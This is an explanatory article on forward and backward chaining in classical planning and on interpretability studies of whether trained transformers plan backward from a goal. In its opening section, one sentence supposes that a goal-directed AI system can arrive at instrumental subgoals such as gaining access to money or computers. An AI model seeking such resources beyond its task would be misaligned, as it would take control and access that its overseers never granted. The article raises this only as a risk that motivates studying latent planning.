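# Backward and Forward Reasoning as Planning Capabilities of Learned AI Systems

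## Forward and backward reasoning explained

In artificial intelligence, planning is the search for a sequence of steps that leads from the current situation to a goal. The search can run forward or backward. In forward reasoning, also called forward chaining, a system starts from known facts or the current state of the world and derives what follows until it reaches the goal. In backward reasoning, or backward chaining, it starts from the goal and works out what must be true first, then what must be true before that, until it reaches conditions that already hold.

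Programmers have written such methods into software since the 1950s, and anyone who reads the code can see which one a program uses. A trained neural network has no such code to read, since its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. A network that solves puzzles or proves theorems might work back from the goal, draw consequences forward, do both, or use a learned shortcut that involves no planning. Which of these it does affects how well it will handle problems that are longer or stranger than those it trained on. It also affects risk, because a system that reasons from a goal to what the goal requires can arrive at instrumental subgoals, which are conditions that matter only as means, such as access to money or computers.

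A small example, worked by hand, is enough to distinguish three things that are easy to confuse: the direction in which a system infers, the order in which it writes down its steps, and the evidence about either.

### Two procedures on one rule base

Forward and backward reasoning are simplest to explain in a small logical language, which artint.info's *Propositional Definite Clauses*, part of an online AI textbook, sets out in full. An atom is a statement with no internal structure, such as "the switch is up". A fact is an atom that the system takes as true. A rule has the form H ← A ∧ B, which means "H if A and B". The atom on the left is the rule's head, and the atoms on the right are its body. Facts and rules together make up a rule base. A goal, or query, is an atom that someone wants to establish. The answer "yes" means that the goal follows from the rule base, while "no" means only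 that it does not follow, not that it is false.

The rule base below is the textbook's own example with capital letters and one added rule, the sixth. The goal is A.

- Facts: D, E
- Rule 1: A ← B ∧ C
- Rule 2: B ← D ∧ E
- Rule 3: B ← G ∧ E
- Rule 4: C ← E
- Rule 5: F ← A ∧ G
- Rule 6: H ← D

Forward chaining keeps a set of established atoms, which at the outset holds just the facts. It looks for a rule whose whole body is in the set and whose head is not, adds the head, and repeats. It stops when the goal appears or when no rule adds anything new. One possible run goes like this:

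| Step | Rule applied | Established so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | facts only | D, E |
| 1 | Rule 6 | D, E, H |
| 2 | Rule 4 | D, E, H, C |
| 3 | Rule 2 | D, E, H, C, B |
| 4 | Rule 1 | D, E, H, C, B, A |

Deriving H was wasted work because the derivation of A doesn't depend on it. A different rule order could have reached A before applying Rule 6, but the procedure uses the goal only to decide when to stop, not to choose the next rule. This waste is trivial with six rules, but with a hundred thousand, nearly everything the procedure derives may be irrelevant to the goal. Rules 3 and 5 never apply, because nothing establishes G.

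Backward chaining keeps a list of atoms still to prove, called subgoals. At first the list holds only the goal. The procedure takes a subgoal from the list, picks a rule with that subgoal as its head, and replaces the subgoal with the atoms in the rule's body. A fact has no body, so a subgoal that matches a fact is removed without adding new ones. The proof is complete when the list is empty. If no fact or rule has the subgoal as its head, the current attempt fails, and the procedure returns to its last choice of rule and tries another.

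| Step | Subgoal taken | Matched with | Still to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | A |
| 1 | A | Rule 1 | B, C |
| 2 | B | Rule 3 | G, E, C |
| 3 | G | nothing | fails; back to B, C |
| 4 | B | Rule 2 | D, E, C |
| 5 | D | fact | E, C |
| 6 | E | fact | C |
| 7 | C | Rule 4 | E |
| 8 | E | fact | (empty) |

This run never touches H or F, but it wastes work at step 2 by opening a subgoal, G, that nothing can meet. G failed immediately here, but if a long chain of rules had led to G, with a missing fact at the far end, the procedure might have followed the whole chain before giving up. artint.info therefore recommends starting with the subgoal most likely to fail. The order of subgoals affects only the amount of work, since the procedure must prove all of them anyway, whereas choosing the wrong rule can make the attempt fail.

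The run also proved E twice, once for B and once for C. Forward chaining avoids this repetition because it uses each rule at most once, so with suitable indexing its running time grows in proportion to the size of the rule base. Backward chaining can even run forever. Given the rules "A if B" and "B if A", a naive version keeps replacing A with B and B with A unless the programmer adds a check for cycles. Forward chaining halts immediately on the same two rules because it finds nothing to apply.

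For this language, the two methods can prove exactly the same atoms. According to artint.info, the rules found by a backward search also serve as a forward proof, and a forward proof can be converted into a backward derivation. A finished proof therefore does not reveal the direction of the search. For example, "D and E give B; E gives C; B and C give A" describes the proof found by either run above. The wasted steps often do reveal the direction. A stray H suggests forward chaining, and an abandoned G suggests backward chaining.

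### Planning with actions

In planning proper the steps are actions that change the world, and a fact that holds now may stop holding later. The standard notation comes from STRIPS, a planning language from the early 1970s. A state is a set of facts. An action *a* has preconditions, pre(*a*), which must hold before anyone can carry it out; added facts, add(*a*), which it makes true; and deleted facts, del(*a*), which it makes false. Going forward is easy. If every precondition of *a* holds in state *s*, the next state is

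succ(*s*, *a*) = (*s* minus del(*a*)) together with add(*a*).

Going backward requires a different operation, goal regression. The input is a set of goal facts *g* and an action that might come last in the plan, and the output is the set of facts that must hold just before that action. Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression*, define it as

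regr(*g*, *a*) = (*g* minus add(*a*)) together with pre(*a*),

and allow it only if *a* adds at least one fact in *g* and deletes none. In words: cross off whatever the action supplies, then write in whatever the action needs.

Their running example has a robot and a dog in the kitchen and a cake in the backyard. The goal is to have the cake in the kitchen. Regression starts with that one fact and works through the plan from its last action to its first:

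| Action | What must hold just before it |
|---|---|
| put down the cake in the kitchen | robot in kitchen, robot holding cake |
| move from backyard to kitchen | robot in backyard, robot holding cake |
| pick up the cake in the backyard | robot in backyard, cake in backyard, hand free |
| move from kitchen to backyard | robot in kitchen, cake in backyard, hand free |

Everything in the bottom row is true at the start, so the search ends, and the robot carries out the actions from the bottom row up. This backward search never considers the dog. A forward search would track the dog's location in every state and would also have to consider picking up the dog as one of the robot's possible first moves.

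The formula's two conditions rule out actions that add nothing in *g*, which would be useless as a last step, and actions that delete something in *g*, which would undo part of the goal. artint.info's *Regression Planning* gives an example with a coffee-delivery robot. The goal is that Sam, a customer, no longer wants coffee and that the robot has coffee in hand. Delivering coffee satisfies Sam but leaves the robot empty-handed, so the last action has to be picking up coffee. Regression thus determines the order of the two actions, which a forward planner might have had to discover by trying both orders.

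Even with both conditions in place, the formula allows some subgoals that no state could satisfy. Suppose the cake robot's goal is to be in the kitchen holding the cake. Picking up the cake in the backyard adds "holding cake" and deletes nothing in the goal, so the formula permits it. The resulting subgoal requires the robot to be in the kitchen and the backyard at once. This is the planning counterpart of G in the rule base. The formula treats the two locations as unrelated facts, so someone has to add the rule that a robot can be in only one place. If location is a variable with a single value at any time, a planner can detect the contradiction and drop the branch.

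A backward search can also loop. *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024) gives the example of a robot that must end up at dock 3 carrying a container. If the last action is a move from dock 1 to dock 3, the action before it could be a move from dock 3 to dock 1, which brings back the original goal. To prevent such loops, the book's procedure records earlier subgoals and abandons any branch that repeats one. A stricter version also abandons a branch if its new subgoal contains all the conditions of an earlier one plus others, since a shorter plan already handles that case.

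### What the direction costs

In a tree with six levels below the root and three children per node, a forward search from the root for one particular leaf may have to check up to 3⁶ = 729 leaves. A backward search from that leaf finds the same path in six steps, because each node has only one parent.

Forward search takes less computation than backward search when few moves are available from the start but a great many situations could have led to the goal. In chess, for example, a typical position allows a few dozen moves, but an astronomical number of positions count as checkmate, so choosing a move by working back from all of them is impractical. Forward search also works better when a system can recognise a goal but cannot easily work out what precedes it, as when it must write a program that passes a set of tests. And if many queries will draw on the same facts, reasoning forward once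 to derive all the consequences and then looking up the answers can save computation.

The lecture notes *AI Planning* (Nebel and Mattmüller, 2013) also list bidirectional search, which works forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two searches meet. If a solution is six steps long, with three choices per step in both directions, each search goes three steps deep and ends in 3³ = 27 states. Together they have about 54 end states, compared with 729 for a search in one direction. With *b* choices per step and *d* steps, bidirectional search has about 2 × *b*^(*d*/2) end states, and a search in one direction has *b*^*d*. For a twelve-step solution with three choices per step, these come to 1,458 and 531,441.

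Searching from both ends saves work only if the program can compute predecessors as well as successors and keeps at least one set of end states in memory to detect when the two searches meet. It would not help in the tree with single parents, because the backward search alone takes six steps.

Planning problems have other asymmetries. Helmert (2008) observes in *AI Planning* that forward search starts from one state and each action leads to one successor, while backward search starts from a set of goal states, since the goal usually leaves most facts open. Ruml quantifies the difference in the slides for *Lecture 17, CS 730*. With *n* facts, each true or false, there are 2ⁿ states but 3ⁿ possible subgoals, because a subgoal can require a fact, forbid it or leave it open. For ten facts, that is 1,024 states and 59,049 subgoals. Backward search may well have fewer branches at each step, but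 its search space is larger.

In practice, forward planners have done better than the tree example would suggest. Ghallab and colleagues note that backward search can grow very large because one type of action can have many instances relevant to a goal. They also report that, for standard planning problems, most researchers have switched to forward search from plan-space planning, a relative of backward search that repairs gaps in an unfinished plan. Forward search became so strong because of better heuristics, which estimate how far a state is from the goal.

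Several of those estimates come from reasoning backward. One that they describe, the additive heuristic, estimates the cost of reaching a goal fact by adding the cost of an action that produces it to the estimated costs of that action's preconditions, and so on back to facts that already hold, which cost 0. In the cake problem, where every action costs 1, the estimate for having the cake in the kitchen is 3, made up of 1 for putting it down, 0 for being in the kitchen (the robot is already there) and 2 for holding the cake (one move and one pick-up). The true cost is 4, since the robot must also move back to the kitchen, which the estimate omits. The heuristic is rough, but HSP, a planner that relied on estimates of this kind, performed excellently in the 1998 planning competition.

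A planner like that searches forward from state to state and, at each state, reasons backward from the goal to decide where to go next. It is neither purely a forward planner nor purely a backward one, and there is no reason to expect a trained network to fit either category more neatly.

### From means-ends analysis to Prolog

The terms "forward chaining" and "backward chaining" are nearly as old as AI research, but their meanings have shifted. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, describe the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, the logic treatise by Whitehead and Russell. One of its methods is what is now called backward chaining. To prove B, the program finds a known theorem "A implies B" and then tries to prove A. The program also had methods named "forward chaining" and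 "backward chaining", but both worked back from the goal. To prove "a implies c", forward chaining took a known theorem "a implies b" and left "b implies c" to prove, while backward chaining took a known theorem "b implies c" and left "a implies b". The names referred to which end of the implication the program filled in. The rest of this discussion uses the terms in their modern sense.

Newell and Simon had written their *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* by the end of 1958. The General Problem Solver's central method was means-ends analysis. The program compares the current situation with the goal, picks out a difference, and chooses an operation that reduces it. If the operation does not yet apply, meeting its conditions becomes a subgoal. A trace on the reference page *General Problem Solver* shows the end of a logic problem, where the program has to turn "(P or Q) and R" into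 "(Q or P) and R". It finds a difference in the left part, sets a goal of applying a rule to that part, checks that the part fits the rule's condition, applies the rule, and finds the two expressions identical. Means-ends analysis therefore mixes forward and backward reasoning, since the expression moves forward one legal change at a time but the program chooses each change by working from the goal. Chen, in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, describes STRIPS as a refinement of the General Problem Solver's idea, and STRIPS kept the focus on what an action requires and what it changes. Chen traces goal regression to 1972 work by Fikes, Hart and Nilsson on the robot Shakey, and its formal definition to Waldinger a few years later.

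The choice of direction became a practical matter in expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* equates forward chaining with "data-directed inference" and says that MYCIN, a medical program, mainly used backward chaining. The teaching page *Rule-Based Expert Systems* summarizes MYCIN's method. To establish a diagnosis, the program first checks whether it is already in the data. If not, the program finds a rule that concludes it and tries to establish each of the rule's conditions in the same way. If no rule concludes it, the program asks the user. With the rule base above, it would have asked the physician about G. Working backward is useful in a clinic because the program asks only about matters that bear on the diagnosis being considered.

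Logic programming turned the backward procedure into a general way of computing. A Prolog program is a set of rules much like the six above. To run it, a user poses a query, and the interpreter reduces the query to subgoals in an order that the programmer controls. Other systems, including many deductive databases, run rules of the same form forward, so the direction of reasoning depends on the procedure that applies the rules.

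### Inside a trained network

Nobody writes that procedure into a neural network. Most language models are transformers, neural networks that operate on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, its activations, and sends these lists up through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a change and adds it to the list at each token position. Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream.

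Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. At each position, the network assigns weights to other positions and copies in a weighted blend of their information. In a standard language model, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. After the final layer, the network uses the activations at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

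A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many reasoning steps it can do in sequence before it must produce a token. If each layer performs one step of chaining, a six-layer model can perform six in sequence. For a longer chain, the model has to do several steps in parallel or use intermediate results that it has written out. A language model can write out these results in a chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before its answer.

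Next-token prediction is the usual way to train such a model. Training runs the model on a large amount of text and, at each position, adjusts the network's numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. In reinforcement learning, the system instead produces its own actions or answers and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Both methods reward results, whatever internal procedure produces them, so neither prescribes a direction of reasoning.

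Suppose a language model reads the six rules and writes the proof of A in forward order, without mentioning H. The text is compatible with three explanations of how the model avoided the wasted step. It may have worked back from A in its activations before writing anything, which would be latent planning, or planning that does not show in the output. It may have derived everything forward internally and written down only the useful part. Or it may have seen thousands of similar proofs and guessed well.

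Newell and colleagues had the Logic Theorist print its subproblems as it worked, much as a person might think aloud. They remarked that, for the machine, they could determine exactly how the printout corresponded to the internal processes. This was possible because they had written the program. With a trained network, researchers have to establish this correspondence by experiment, and they have two main tools for doing so.

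A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a given piece of information from a network's activations. To look for backward chaining, a researcher might run the network on thousands of rule bases, record the activations at some layer, and train a probe to predict whether B is a subgoal of the query. If the probe does well on rule bases it was not trained on, that layer contains the information in a form a simple classifier can extract.

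A probe can find information in a network's activations that the network does not use. The query and the rules are in the input, and a network retains much of its input whether or not it needs it. Rule 1 mentions A and B together, so traces of that rule may be enough for a probe to label B a subgoal of A, even in a network that only chains forward. A probe with too much capacity can also compute the answer itself from the query and the rules. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe simple and by comparing it with probes trained on untrained networks or on shuffled labels. These controls make it less likely that the probe is computing the answer, but they cannot show that later layers use the information.

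In a causal intervention, the researcher changes the network's activations and checks whether its behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts. If one pattern of activations represents "B is the current subgoal", then replacing it with the pattern for "C is the current subgoal" should make the network turn to the rules for C. The prediction has to be specific because almost any large disturbance will change what a network does. A useful experiment therefore compares the chosen edit with random edits of the same size. Interventions can still mislead. An edit may push the network into a condition that never arises in normal use, and a null result may mean only that the network holds the same information in a second place. Even so, a successful and specific intervention is much stronger evidence of latent planning than a probe alone.

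The direction of reasoning is easily confused with a neural network's "forward pass" and "backward pass". The forward pass is the computation from input to output. The backward pass takes place in training, and works back through the layers from the error in the output to calculate how each of the network's weights should change. Neither term refers to the direction of reasoning, and a network that chains backward from a goal does so during its forward pass. Interpretability researchers also use "forward planning" to mean choosing a word in advance, and "backward planning" to mean shaping the earlier words to lead up to it.

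## A small transformer that finds a path by working back from the goal

The clearest known example of backward chaining in a trained network is a small transformer that finds paths through trees. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) explains what each layer does and tests that explanation by changing the network's activations.

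Each problem is a tree of 16 nodes in which no node has more than two children. The input lists the tree's 15 edges as parent-child pairs in random order, followed by the goal and the root. The goal is always a leaf, a node with no children. The model has to output the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time.

The first step is often the hardest. If the root has two children, the model can't tell from the children alone which one leads to the goal, so it has to work out most of the path before it outputs anything. It can't use a chain of thought, because it learns to output only the path.

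The model has six layers, each with one attention head, and 1.2 million trainable parameters. Brinkmann and colleagues trained it by next-token prediction on 150,000 trees and report that it found the whole path correctly in 99.7% of 15,000 trees it had never seen. Memorisation can't explain this, since there are more than 10¹⁹ ways to build and label such a tree.

Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, reran the experiment and found two flaws in the released code. The code scored single tokens rather than whole paths, and its tree generator always gave a child a higher number than its parent when the parent lay off the correct path, which leaked a clue to the answer. After fixing both flaws, they found that their model still got 99.9% of whole paths right, and they confirmed the original findings about how the model works.

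### Climbing one edge per layer

Maltoni and Ferrara give an example with root 4 and goal 9. The edges, in the order in which the model receives them, are:

11→7, 8→2, 12→3, 11→15, 6→14, 4→8, 10→12, 15→6, 2→5, 4→13, 12→0, 6→1, 8→11, 5→9, 13→10

The correct path is 4, 8, 2, 5, 9. The model would face no choices going backward, but going forward it would have to choose between 8 and 13 at 4, and between 2 and 11 at 8.

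For each edge, layer 1 copies the parent into the child's position, so the position of the 9 in "5→9" now holds both numbers. It also copies the goal to the final position in the text, where the model makes its prediction.

The later layers contain what Brinkmann and colleagues call deduction heads. A deduction head takes the last node reached at the final position, finds the edge in which that node is the child, and copies in the parent. It resembles the induction head, a mechanism that researchers had already found in language models. If A was followed by B earlier in a text, an induction head predicts B when A appears again, whereas a deduction head goes from B back to A.

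| Layer | Edge used | Nodes at the final position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 9 |
| 2 | 5→9 | 9, 5 |
| 3 | 2→5 | 9, 5, 2 |
| 4 | 8→2 | 9, 5, 2, 8 |
| 5 | 4→8 | 9, 5, 2, 8, 4 |

The climb has now reached the root, so the head in layer 6 doesn't act as a deduction head. The model outputs 8, the node just below the root. For the next node, it climbs from 9 again, but only as far as 8, and outputs 2. The model therefore infers the path from the goal back to the root but writes it starting from the root, so anyone who saw only the output might take it for forward reasoning.

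Brinkmann and colleagues used probes to check the preparatory steps. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only if a probe finds most of the right answers and gives few wrong ones. At the child's position, a probe for the complete edge scored 0.11 before layer 1 and 1.00 after it. At the parent's position, the score rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, as expected, because the parent comes first in the pair and a position can't use information from later ones. At the positions where the model predicts the path, the score of a probe for the goal rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

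For the climb itself they used a causal intervention called causal scrubbing. According to their hypothesis, the head in layer 3 writes the node two edges above the goal and nothing else that matters. If so, its output on one tree should work equally well on any other tree with the same node in that place. They swapped the outputs of each head between such pairs of trees and measured how much of the model's performance survived:

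share recovered = (*L*_scrubbed − *L*_random) / (*L*_model − *L*_random)

Here *L* is the error on test problems, measured for the model with swapped outputs, for uniform guessing and for the intact model. A share of 1 means the swap did no harm, and a share of 0 means the model did no better than guessing. For paths of up to five edges, the share was close to 1.

A head that had no effect on the answer would also pass this test, so the result needs other support. The attention patterns show the final position attending to the correct edge at each layer, and the weights of the first two layers match the proposed operations. Brinkmann and colleagues couldn't check the later layers in the same way because the attention heads there also interact through other parts of the network, which makes the calculation intractable. Together, these findings are strong evidence that the model chains backward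 on short paths.

### Paths longer than the network is deep

Layer 1 is used for preparation, so a network with *L* layers can climb at most *L* − 1 edges in this way. A six-layer network can climb at most five edges, but a path in a 16-node tree can have up to 15. The model still solves most of the longer problems by climbing from several places at once.

At each position that Brinkmann and colleagues call a register token, the model starts from some node of the tree and climbs layer by layer, just as it does from the goal at the final position. Register tokens are punctuation marks, or nodes whose information layer 1 has already copied elsewhere, so the model can use their positions as working memory. In the last layers, it copies these partial paths to the final position and joins them where they overlap. If the final position holds B→C→G and a register token holds A→E→B, the model can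 move from B to A without climbing the edges one by one.

Suppose the goal lies eight edges below the root. After four layers, the climb from the goal has covered three edges, leaving five. If a register token happened to start where that climb stopped, it has covered the next three edges in the meantime, and merging the two paths leaves two edges. A second register token might cover those.

Brinkmann and colleagues call the starting nodes subgoals, which is misleading because the model selects them before the goal appears in the text. The choice depends mostly on the token's position. At position 36, for example, the model usually starts from node 6, but it uses another node if 6 is a leaf or hasn't yet appeared in the list. The model computes each partial path backward, from child to parent, whether or not the goal will require it.

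A probe at the register tokens recovered the predicted partial paths after layer 4 with an F1 score of 0.93. To test whether the model uses these paths, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the activations at those positions with activations from another tree. The swap had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little at five, and a significant effect on longer ones. This is the pattern expected from the circuit, since climbing from the goal is enough for paths of up to five edges.

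If all this fails, the model falls back on a forward check, one step deep. The heads in the last two layers raise the scores of the current node's children that have children of their own, and lower the scores of leaves. In the tree above, a model that had reached 11 on the way to 14 would score 15 above 7, because 7 is a dead end. The check works best on long paths, because a 16-node tree with a long path has few nodes left for side branches. Probes for the children of the current node and for whether they are leaves scored about 0.5 after layer 5 and above 0.95 after layer 6. When Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the scrubbing but left the contributions of register tokens and leaf checks in the last two layers untouched, they recovered most of the model's performance on paths of all lengths.

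So depth limits a single climb but not necessarily the whole search. If a network merged paths at every position and every layer, the longest known path could double with each layer, and four doublings, from one edge to sixteen, would be enough for a 15-edge path. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a network of *k* layers that looks ahead 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps, and proves that training can produce it if the examples include suitable written steps. Six layers would give 9 steps and twelve would give 513, compared with 5 and 11 for a climb of one edge per layer.

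### When training produces such a circuit

The model was trained only on root-to-goal paths, with no instruction to work backward, and backward chaining happened to be an efficient way to predict them. Maltoni and Ferrara's experiments suggest why the model learned this method. The last node of a path is easy to predict because it is the goal, and the node before it requires only one lookup. Early in training, their model was much more accurate on nodes near the goal than near the root, and on short paths than on long ones. It could learn to climb one edge and then extend the same operation, so the data served as a curriculum without being sorted by difficulty.

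The model didn't learn when they removed that curriculum and asked it only whether a given leaf was reachable from the root, to be answered with 0 or 1. In principle, the same circuit would solve this task. On the original, flawed data, the model reached 80–90% accuracy by using the leaked clue. Once they removed the clue, accuracy stayed at 50–60%, not much better than chance.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, removed the curriculum in another way. They used star graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead out from one start node. They trained each model on branches of a single length, with only the first node of the correct branch as the answer. An eight-layer transformer with one head per layer, which could trace seven steps by Brinkmann and colleagues' estimate, learned to plan up to three steps but failed at four. Adding layers didn't help. In the successful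 cases with three or more branches, the model's attention concentrated on the path between the goal and the start, which suggests that it had learned to trace the path backward. Training failed to discover plans as deep as the layers could carry out.

Training can also teach a model to write the backward steps out, in which case it needs hardly any depth. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, prove that a transformer with a single layer can learn to write the path from the goal to the root. At each step the model has a current node, beginning with the goal, and has to attend to the edge in which that node is the child. It scores the edges with a matrix *B*, the only part of this network that training changes. If *aᵢ* is the list of numbers that represents node *i*, then for current node *i* an edge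 with child *j* gets the score

score = *aⱼ*ᵀ *B* *aᵢ*.

The model works if this score is a large number α when *i* and *j* are the same node, and 0 when they are not. In a tree with 14 edges, the model divides its attention among 16 items (the edges, the root and the goal) at the first step. When α is 0, the right edge gets 1/16 of the attention. When α is 5 it gets 91%, and when α is 10 it gets 99.9%.

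Training begins with *B* at zero, so all scores are equal. Yang and colleagues show that gradient descent, the standard method of reducing error by many small adjustments, keeps raising the scores of matching nodes while the others stay small. The training error falls below any chosen level ε after a number of steps that grows roughly as 1/ε. The trained model also handles trees of other shapes and sizes, provided their labels come from the same set.

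To produce the root-to-goal path, the model in the proof first writes the path from goal to root and then writes it again in reverse. This takes two attention heads, one to find the next node and one to track the stage, which changes when the path reaches the root. The bound on training time is higher, growing roughly as 1/ε^(3/2). Yang and colleagues also trained such models on perfect binary trees, in which every node above the bottom level has exactly two children, and tested them on 1,024 random trees whose nodes had zero to three children. The test error fell almost to zero in both tasks.

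The proof assumes perfect binary trees in training and orthogonal node representations, among other simplifications. More importantly, it assumes that the training examples contain every backward step. The theorem therefore shows that gradient descent can learn backward chaining from demonstrations, but it doesn't explain why Brinkmann and colleagues' model learned it without any.

Maltoni and Ferrara show that the order in which a shallow network writes a path strongly affects how well it learns the task. A two-layer model trained to write the path from root to leaf was right only 54% of the time after 50 passes through the data, but it reached 99.7% after two passes when trained to write from leaf to root. Depth and written steps can thus replace each other to some extent, and a model with few layers needs to write the steps out.

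### Finding a path by distance

A network can also find paths without chaining in either direction. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to predict shortest paths in undirected graphs of up to ten nodes, which could contain loops. The models reached about 99% accuracy on graphs they had not seen, and Cohen and colleagues found no sign of a step-by-step search inside them.

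The models seem to place the edges on a kind of map instead. After the first layer, the distance between two edges' representations roughly reflects how far apart the edges are in the graph. These distances correlate at about 0.92 with distances from a spectral embedding, a standard method that assigns coordinates to the parts of a graph so that closely connected parts are close together. In the second layer, some heads attend to the edges at the current node and others to the edges at the target. The model can then move along whichever edge at the current node is nearest on this map to an edge at the target.

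Cohen and colleagues wrote this procedure as an ordinary program, which they call Spectral Line Navigation, and it found the shortest path in 99.32% of test cases. The program's success doesn't prove that the transformer uses the same procedure, and most of their evidence is correlational. But the account did yield a testable prediction, because a full map needs at least as many dimensions as the graph has edges, and a ten-node graph can have 45. Models with 64 dimensions learned the task, while models with 32 learned it only when the graphs had no more than about 25 edges.

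In classical planning terms, this resembles forward search guided by a heuristic. The goal affects every step, but the model never computes what reaching it requires. High accuracy on a path-finding test therefore can't show that a network chains backward.

Some graphs also don't suit a map. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports that transformers learned to tell almost perfectly whether two points in a grid are connected, but failed to generalise on graphs made of separate chains. It suggests this is because a grid fits into a space of few dimensions and a set of disconnected chains doesn't.

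### Larger graphs

Trees are an easy case for backward chaining because each node has only one parent. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) used directed graphs without loops, in which a node may have several parents, so a search can take a wrong turn going forward or backward. Given a start and a goal, the model had to name the next node on a path between them. The paper measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps the model must search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

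Performance depended heavily on the training data. Simple random graphs rarely require a lookahead of more than one or two, and a model trained on them did badly even at a lookahead of five. A six-layer model trained on 883 million graphs with lookaheads spread evenly up to 20 was almost perfect on every test set. Another model, trained on lookaheads of up to 12, could handle 13 and 14 but nothing higher.

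To see how the successful models worked, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights and traced the effects on the answer. They found that the models merge paths at every node at once. Each position accumulates the set of nodes it can reach, and each layer merges these sets, so the reach can grow exponentially with the number of layers. They note that the sets could equally hold the nodes from which a position is reachable, so the method has no fixed direction. It is more like working out many connections in parallel and then reading off the one needed for the answer.

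As the graphs grew, however, fewer training runs succeeded, until success became very rare. Larger models were no better at the task, and with graphs of up to 31 nodes, Saparov and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and the amount of training it needed. Writing out steps helped less than Yang and colleagues' proof might suggest. Models that wrote out a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying the next, needed only a few layers, but they too struggled on larger graphs.

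Saparov and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to produce robust search, though they allow that much larger models or a deliberate curriculum might. Their models were tiny, with hidden dimensions as small as 16, so the scaling result is weak evidence about models many thousands of times larger. The result about training data is more likely to carry over, because Maltoni and Ferrara, as well as Xu and colleagues, found the same sensitivity to training data in different tasks.

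### From a toy model to a large one

Next-token prediction can produce latent backward chaining, as it did in Brinkmann and colleagues' model. Learning only to predict the next word therefore doesn't rule out a language model's working back from a goal, and neither does writing its answers in forward order.

This doesn't show that large language models do the same. The tree model uses all its layers for one task, whereas a language model must use its layers for a great many. The original version also had separate tokens for a node as parent and as child, which makes edges easier to find, though Maltoni and Ferrara's version did not use them. Although the training lists were in random order, Brinkmann and colleagues analysed the circuit only on lists that start with the leaves and end with the root. They report preliminary signs of similar mechanisms for other orders, with different register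 tokens. A full account of a large model is a long way off, since the account of even this small network covers only some of the inputs it handles.

The most direct comparison with large models comes from Xu and colleagues, who gave the star-graph task to models of very different sizes and allowed no written reasoning. Trained on the task, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to plan five steps ahead, only two more than the transformer with 1.6 million parameters. GPT-5.4, which they could test only with examples in the prompt, managed seven. When the trained language models failed on longer branches, they mostly named a node on the correct branch but too far along it, as a model would if it worked back from the goal and ran out of steps. These errors fit backward chaining, but nobody intervened on the models' activations to test that explanation.

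The limit nearly disappeared when Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the steps back from the goal. Those models solved problems twenty steps deep, the deepest in the experiment, after 20 training updates. A model is therefore more likely to work through a long backward chain in its written reasoning than within a single pass, unless its training has included many shorter versions of the same problem.

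## Why predicting one token at a time can fail to teach planning

The tree model learned to work back from the goal when trained only on next-token prediction, but the same training fails on an even simpler graph. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduced the star graph task to show why. Paths of equal length lead out from one start node, as in the version Xu and colleagues used, but the model has to write the whole path to the goal, not just its first node. The input lists the edges in random order, followed by the start and the goal, which is the end of one of the paths.

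*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with the edges 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, in which the path from the start, 3, to the goal, 0, is 3→6→0. Working forward from 3, the model would have to choose between 7 and 6, and could only tell which was right by following the edges onward. Working backward from 0, it has no choice to make, because the only edge into 0 comes from 6.

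Only the step from the start node is hard. Every later node has at most one outgoing edge, so a model that has written the right first node can reach the goal just by following edges.

### The Clever Hans shortcut

Next-token training uses teacher forcing, which means the network predicts each token of the answer from the correct tokens before it, even where it would have written something else. In a star graph, the network therefore always has the previous node of the correct path in its input. It can find the edge that starts at that node and copy the node at the other end, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

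The network learns this shortcut quickly, and from then on the later nodes produce almost no error to learn from. The shortcut doesn't work for the first node. To predict that node correctly, the network has to chain several backward lookups in a single pass, and training doesn't reward it for getting only some of them right. With ten candidate operations for each of four lookups, there would be 10,000 combinations to search. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, prove that once a network has perfected the shortcut, learning the correct path is at least as hard as learning parity, the task of telling whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Parity is hard to learn by gradient descent because a method that ignores even one bit does no better than guessing.

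Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a non-transformer network, on sets of 200,000 graphs. On graphs with up to ten paths, the models fitted their training data but found the correct path in new graphs only about as often as they would by guessing. When the researchers chose the first node for them at random, the models followed the path from that node to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

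This differs from the more familiar criticism of next-token prediction that small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of error per token has about an 87% chance of at least one error in 200 tokens. A program that checks the output and backtracks might repair such errors, but it can't recover a plan that the model never learned to make. In the star graph, the error comes at the first step. Given the correct first node, a small transformer made few mistakes even on paths of length 40.

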